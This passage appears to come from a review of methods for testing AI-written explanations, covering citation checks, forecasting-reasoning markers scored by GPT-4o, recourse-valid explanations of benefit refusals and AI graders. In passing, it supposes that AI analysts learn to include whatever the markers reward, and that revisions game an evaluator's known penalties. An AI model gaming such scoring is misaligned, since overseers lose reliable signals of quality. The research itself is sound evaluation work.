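Comparing explanations with human reasons was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. On an automated scale from 0 to 100 for how much of the annotator's reasoning an explanation covered, explanations of right verdicts scored 36 to 39 and explanations of wrong verdicts scored 21 to 23. But a judge that prefers the response the annotator rejected will give different reasons, and anyone who has the annotator's reasons usually has the annotator's verdict too, so they can check the judge's verdict directly.

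### Do the sources support the explanation?

A fact-checking explanation makes claims about documents, so testers can compare it with those documents. The most direct method is to read the passage each sentence cites and decide whether it supports the sentence. Suppose an explanation contains five factual sentences. Four have a citation, and three of the cited passages support their sentences. Then 60% of the sentences have support, and 75% of the citations are correct. An evaluator could raise the second figure by citing a source only for its safest sentence, so testers need both figures.

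Citation masking, in which Xing, Baldwin and Lau had people restore deleted citations, tests whether a reader can trace each statement to its source.

Suppose the sources for the bus-lane verdict are the transport report and a council press release. People will easily match "the 40% figure belongs to one route of six" to the report, but they may have to guess the source of "officials have discussed the new lanes" because it could be either document. Masking therefore exposes vague sentences and misplaced citations, which readers may miss when they rate an explanation as a whole.

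However, a citation can be easy to restore and still be wrong, so somebody still has to read the cited passage. If the explanation said "the report found a 40% cut on all six routes", everyone would attach the transport report, and the sentence would pass the masking test even though it doesn't match the report.

Neither test catches an omission. "One route recorded a 40% cut" is true, specific and properly cited, but leaves out the other five routes. A coverage score could catch this if the model that lists the important issues had read the whole report.

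Automatic scorers can also reward citations that do no work, such as the discarded documents that Truong and Tian's program listed as sources.

### Do better explanations go with better judgements?

Unlike judgements in most fields, forecasts can be tested against what later happens. For *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used data from a tournament on world politics and economics that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities and could explain them in writing. The researchers analysed 55,463 forecasts with explanations of at least ten words.

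Researchers defined 60 markers of good or bad reasoning and predicted how each would relate to forecast accuracy. One marker is "statistical reasoning", such as looking up how often similar events happened in the past. Another is "simplification bias", or reducing a complicated situation to a simple one. GPT-4o read each forecast with its explanation and scored every marker 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), which cost about $400. A statistical model then combined the markers into a single score, leaving out ten that hardly ever appeared.

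The researchers compared each forecast with the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts to allow for hard questions. Suppose that median was 0.6, a forecaster said 0.8, and the event happened. The median's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the forecaster's is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, so the forecaster did better by 0.12. The researchers also calculated average accuracy relative to others on the same questions for each person who explained at least ten forecasts in a season.

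The table shows how strongly the combined marker score and some alternatives correlated with accuracy, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. The rows cover different groups of forecasts, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Alternative | Single forecasts: markers / alternative | Forecasters: markers / alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Older text-analysis programs | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.51 / 0.39 |
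| Human ratings in the tournament | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.50 / 0.40 |
| Human ratings in a later study | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.46 / 0.33 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.55 / 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.19 is weak. If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, the better-explained of two forecasts would be more accurate about 56% of the time. With a correlation of 0.51, the person with the better explanations would be the more accurate forecaster about 67% of the time. Correlations for single forecasts will be low because a sensible forecast of 10% looks bad whenever the unlikely event happens. Averaging many forecasts removes much of the effect of luck.

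The markers were better at finding bad forecasts than good ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score, those in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average, and those in the third-lowest by 0.04. Above that, accuracy hardly rose. Extreme confidence and confirmation bias counted most against a single forecast, and agreement between the explanation and the probability counted most in its favour. That agreement resembles coherence, which did little to identify wrong verdicts in Mikhailov and colleagues' experiment. But incoherence can still reveal a bad forecast, because a forecaster who writes that an event is unlikely and enters 80% may have made a slip.

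Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness on a five-point scale, following a checklist from their training. Their ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.07. The raters favored longer explanations, with the square root of the word count correlating at 0.62 with their ratings but at −0.03 with accuracy. After controlling for the other features, extreme confidence was almost unrelated to their ratings, although it was one of the best predictors of a bad forecast.

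However, the raters saw only the explanation, whereas GPT-4o also saw the probability, which makes it easier to spot extreme confidence and mismatches with the explanation. Extreme confidence matters because someone who says 95% risks a much larger error than someone who says 60%. The researchers had also used earlier seasons to weight the markers to predict accuracy, but had asked the raters about usefulness. The results therefore show that ratings of usefulness are a poor guide to accuracy, but not that people would do worse than GPT-4o with the same information and aim. Even with these advantages, the markers' lead across 141 forecasters (0.50 against 0.40) could have been due to chance.

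In the later study, which included 42,809 rated explanations, people did slightly better than the markers on single forecasts and clearly worse across forecasters. Its questions were settled in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model couldn't have relied on memorized outcomes, as it might have in the original tournament.

A forecaster's track record was still the best guide to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the markers. The markers are most useful when a forecaster has no track record. They were also slightly better than the track record at predicting the accuracy of single forecasts, since even a good forecaster sometimes writes a careless one.

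### Does acting on the explanation work?

People often want an explanation so that they can do something about the decision. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the $100,000 limit and it owns a home it could live in, either of which disqualifies it. The language model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets were too high. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would still be refused because of the home.

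Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites, but not the person's request, could reverse the decision. When several reasons apply, the person has to remove all of them. One change is enough only if the reasons share a fact, as when two rules require membership of the same group.

Because these decisions follow written rules, a program can work out exactly which changes would reverse a refusal. The study used seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. In six of them, addressing a single reason was not enough to reverse at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more reasons.

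Twenty language models then explained a sample of the refusals. When a refusal had only one reason, checking whether the explanation named a true reason was a good way to identify the explanations that worked. This check scored 0.93 for the smaller models, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When a refusal had several reasons, the check scored 0.49 across all 20 models. In these cases, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason would have left the person refused again.

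LLM judges had the same problem. When Arunkumar asked them the usual question, whether the stated reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation. A strong judge was able to identify the failures when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work.

The measure accepts an explanation if some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't say which change. An explanation that listed every fact the person could change would pass whenever success was possible, so Arunkumar also reports the share of cited facts that contributed to the refusal. In the three sets of benefit rules, facts that people can't reasonably change were enough to cause 45% to 86% of the refusals that had several reasons. The most useful explanation in those cases would tell people not to reapply.

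A platform could run a similar test on its fact-checker by having a program revise a few hundred posts in line with their explanations and counting how many verdicts changed. If the bus-lane post also compared term-time journeys with journeys in the school holidays, the councillor might add "on one route", repost it and get the same label.

But this would only test whether the advice satisfies the evaluator. If the evaluator penalises round percentages and its explanation discloses this, changing 40% to 39.7% will raise the score every time. A fairer test needs a standard outside the evaluator. Li and colleagues had two editor models revise answers using critiques from different judges, then scored the revisions. In two of the three tests, they scored them by checking maths results or running code. Critiques from judges trained with their method led to larger improvements than critiques from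 other judges. But each judge also chose which two of eight draft answers the editor received, so part of the improvement may have come from choosing better drafts.

### Can an explanation stand in for ground truth?

Nobody can look up the answer to some questions, such as whether a city should build a tram line. One proposal is to judge an AI system's answer to such a question by its explanation, so the city would follow whichever analyst makes the better case.

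Testing an explanation for soundness could work reasonably well for rejecting answers. If an analyst's recommendation rests on a misread table of passenger numbers, the test can expose the error even when nobody knows which plan is best. The forecasting results also suggest that poor reasoning is a more useful signal than good reasoning.

Choosing the best of the remaining answers is much harder. They may all be coherent and properly cited, and differ mainly in how much weight they give to noise or rents. A city that asked for twenty reports and picked the most convincing might get the longest one, if its officials reacted as the tournament's raters did. An analyst who had good judgement but struggled to put it into words would lose. AI analysts could also learn to include whatever the markers reward, such as past cases that had no effect on their conclusions.

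The method also needs ground truth. Karvetski and colleagues could tell which markers mattered only because they knew how thousands of forecasts had turned out. A city would have to borrow their weights and hope that the same markers indicate good reasoning about trams as about elections and wars. The weights did carry over to the later study, but that study was also about forecasting.

### When an AI grades the explanation

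In most of this research, another language model judges the explanation. GPT-4o scored the markers, for example, and in Li and colleagues' study GPT-5.5 matched the critiques to human reasons. But if an AI verdict can't be trusted without an explanation, the verdict on that explanation seems to need one too, and so on indefinitely.

One way to limit the problem is to give the grader an easier job than the evaluator's. Deciding whether two sentences give the same reason is simpler than deciding which of two essays is better. When Wang and colleagues switched to a stronger model for the matching, the judges' scores barely changed, so the measure is stable, but both graders could still make the same mistakes.

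AI judges often make the same mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues found that when one of their five best judges was wrong about a comparison, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that the human annotator rejected. Using a grader from another company may not help much, since judges from the same model family agreed with each other hardly more than judges from different families did. The study's automated reader of explanations also made mistakes. It agreed with the human readers on only 72% of the judges' explanations. When an explanation defended a wrong verdict, the automated reader correctly inferred that verdict 70% of the time, compared with 87% for people.

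The regress stops when something other than another AI opinion can settle the question. GPT-4o didn't have to justify its marker scores, because the outcomes of the forecasts showed how useful those scores were. In the study of refused applications, a program calculated which changes would succeed, but a language model still had to identify the facts each explanation cited. Arunkumar therefore checked 200 explanations by hand, and in 95% of cases the hand check and the automated one agreed on whether the explanation worked.

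A newsroom could do something similar with an AI grader that approves its fact-checker's explanations. If editors checked 200 randomly chosen approved explanations against the sources and found 10 unsound, they could be fairly confident, without asking the grader to explain its verdicts, that between 2% and 9% of the explanations it approves are unsound.
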